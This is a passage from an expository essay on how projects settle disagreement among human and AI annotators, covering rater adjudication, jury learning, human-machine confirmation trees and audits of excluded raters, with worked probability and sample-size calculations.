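Reviewers can avoid some of this influence by recording their own answer before they see anyone else's, as Baek and colleagues recommend. In Liu, Huang and colleagues' *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026), however, the specialists who set the reference answers already knew how the AI system had classified each lesion.

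Some projects respond to disagreement by collecting more votes instead of seeking a better-informed opinion. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two raters labelled each item, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. But if one person in five knows what *Gift* means and the first two raters disagree, the next two are 16 times as likely to both be wrong as to both be right. The organisers later used the Dawid-Skene model to remove several low-scoring raters, so a rater who was right could be outvoted and then removed.

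### Written reasons and second thoughts

Adjudication usually ends with one answer, but some questions have several defensible ones. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to separate those answers from mistakes. Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could choose several labels but had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense.

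A label counts as an error only if no one who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. In one pair of sentences, the first says a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater thought the first sentence supported the second, one thought it contradicted it, and two thought it did neither. The first two raters later rejected their own reasons, because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other raters still accepted the argument for a contradiction, so a vote among colleagues would have kept that label even though the rater who gave it had rejected their own reason.

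Of the 878 different labels that the items received, someone still defended 749 after a second look, and the other 129 were errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them, only 42 of the first 100 were errors. An agreement filter that deleted those 100 would have removed 58 labels that someone still defended. The researchers had drawn the sentences from a set known to cause disagreement, so the share of defended labels among those deleted would probably be lower in routine work.

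The procedure takes a lot of time. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or almost 20 minutes per item for the four raters combined. An organiser could save most of that time by asking for reasons only on disputed items. The two rounds also provide information that a single round can't. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses them to separate disagreement caused by difficult items from lasting differences between raters.

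Because raters decide whether their own labels stand, a majority can't delete a lone expert's answer. But a rater who never admits a mistake has no errors under this definition, while an expert who lacks confidence may abandon a correct answer after reading three arguments against it. Raters were also easier on themselves, failing to endorse 11% of their own reasons, while their colleagues failed to endorse 17%. A label can therefore stand because its rater defends it, even if it is false. For a factual question, the organiser still has to check the raters' written reasons, where it is easy to tell "It looks like the English word" from "the dictionary says poison".

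### Models that learn each rater separately

A developer can also keep raters' disagreement in the model. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this with ratings of how toxic online comments are. Its model predicts how each rater would judge a new comment, whereas an ordinary model learns one answer for each comment. The predictions are based on the text, the rater's past answers and characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The user specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws matching raters, predicts their ratings and combines them into a decision.

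On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model. A version that was given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from their groups. When moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the decisions changed.

The method records who gave each answer, so a later user can count the votes differently without collecting new data, but it doesn't show whose votes deserve more weight. If two of the ten seats on a jury go to German speakers, the jury will still translate *Gift* as "present". The user can get the right answer only if they realise that German matters and the dataset records who speaks it. The method therefore gives power to the person who fills the seats, who may choose badly or choose people likely to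 agree with them.

The predictions may also be least accurate for dissenters. The model learns partly from similar raters, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it can rely too heavily on them, especially when it has few answers from a person or group. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested several kinds of model that predict individual raters. The models generally did better on people who tended to agree with others, but there was no significant evidence that they did better on people who had answered more. A model could therefore include an expert by name and still predict that the expert would make the same mistake as the majority.

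### A second person when human and machine disagree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a cheaper form of review for yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right with probability p_H and the machine with probability p_M, and their mistakes are independent. Then

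accuracy = p_H × p_M + p_H² × (1 − p_M) + p_H × (1 − p_H) × p_M

people needed = 2 − [p_H × p_M + (1 − p_H) × (1 − p_M)]

The first line adds the probabilities of the three ways to reach the right answer: the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees, or only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. The second line starts from two people and subtracts the probability that the first person and the machine agree. The table shows the results if people are right 70% of the time and the machine is right 80% of the time.

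| Procedure | Accuracy | People per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70.0% | 1 |
| Majority of three people, with the third asked only if the first two disagree | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Machine alone | 80.0% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 1.38 |

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets, partly because people and machines often made the same mistakes. The best argument for the rule in such cases is that at least one person has agreed to every decision, which may matter for accountability or public trust.

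Baek and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the AI system they tested, used the same arrangement for eye disease. It reduced the number of human readings per image from just over 2 to between 1.02 and 1.11. But the AI system missed 67 images with macular degeneration, and the procedure corrected only 2 to 20 of them, depending on which specialists took part. A miss was corrected only if both specialists saw the disease.

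The choice of the second person, who breaks ties, therefore matters. Suppose one person in five knows German and the machine mistranslates *Gift* as "present". The correct answer, "poison", wins only if both people know German, which happens 4% of the time. If the machine answers "poison", the correct answer still wins only 36% of the time, because the person who breaks the tie usually doesn't know German. If a German speaker always breaks the tie, the correct answer wins 20% of the time when the machine is wrong and 100% of the time when it is right. When the machine is wrong, the other 80% of decisions never reach the German speaker, because the first person makes the same mistake.

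Systems that use only AI can also leave agreed answers unchecked. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), two AI annotators gave matching labels to 217 of 257 papers, and a third model checked only the other 40 against the source. Also checking a random sample of the matching labels would show how often both annotators had been wrong.

### Reviewers who share the error and dissenters who persist

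A dissenter may also be wrong. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI tool in 86 instances, and the tool was right in only ten. Someone who reviewed all 86 would have examined nearly nine for every correct dissent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fracture causes and how much a review costs. Deleting the tool's dissents would usually have been right, but it would also have discarded the ten that could have corrected the majority.

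Organisers can keep persistent dissenters from taking up all the reviewers' time by requiring a reason that someone can check, such as a source or a location in an image. They can also record how often reviewers uphold each person's objections, and put objections from people with the best records first. Someone with a poor record can still submit an objection, but reviewers will reach it later. If organisers have collected meta-predictions, they can also move surprisingly popular answers up the queue.

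The accuracy of that record depends on the reviewers. If a doctor correctly objects to an outdated treatment guideline, reviewers who were taught the same guideline will reject the objection and worsen the doctor's record. The organiser needs a reviewer who relies on different evidence, such as a recent clinical trial.

Requiring discussion to end in full agreement gives a stubborn participant a veto. Two tired colleagues may give in to a third who never does, or a correct dissenter may give in to the other two. Recording any remaining dissent beside the final answer lets reviewers reopen the case when better evidence arrives.

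### An audit of the people a filter excludes

All these procedures depend on informed people remaining in the pool. Light filtering, such as the limit of 5% that *Balancing Quality and Variation* recommends for some tasks, reduces the number of people at risk but doesn't show whether the ones removed knew more. To find out, an organiser can continue to collect answers from some of them:

1. Draw a random sample of the people whom the filter removed for disagreeing, and another of the people it kept. People who failed attention checks belong in a separate group, since their mistakes could hide the others' knowledge.
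2. Give both groups the same new questions and the same pay, but keep the excluded group's answers out of the final data.
3. Settle the questions later from a source outside the pool, such as a biopsy or the outcome of an event. Whoever does this should not know which group gave which answer.
4. Compare the two groups' accuracy on a random set of questions and, separately, on the disputed ones.

The number of answers needed depends on the difference the organiser wants to detect. If the two groups have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for each group is

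n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For accuracies of 75% and 65%, this gives 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 independent judgements per group. Detecting a difference between 70% and 65% would take about 1,370 per group. With 325 per group, the margin of error on the difference is about ±7 percentage points, so a measured difference near zero would not prove that the groups are equally accurate.

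Answers from the same person are not fully independent. If each person answers 20 questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the organiser needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many judgements as if all answers were independent. That is about 634 judgements per group, which takes 32 people. At three minutes a question, the organiser would have to pay for about 64 hours of work across the two groups, and also for establishing the correct answers.

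The organiser should decide in advance which result would lead them to change the filter, and preferably have someone who did not design the filter do the scoring. Excluded people should also learn why they were excluded and be able to contest the decision, as the notices to restricted bettors in Massachusetts are meant to allow. The audit can still fail if the best-informed people refuse to take part, or if the answers treated as correct contain the majority's error.

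An average can also hide a few experts among many careless people. Suppose a filter has removed 100 people. On yes-or-no questions, ten of them are right 95% of the time and the other 90 guess. The group's average accuracy is 54.5%, so the filter looks justified if the people it kept average 70%. But if all 100 answer 20 questions, nearly all of the experts will get at least 16 right, while on average fewer than one of the 90 guessers will. A second set of questions would expose any lucky guessers, and the organiser could then readmit only the experts.
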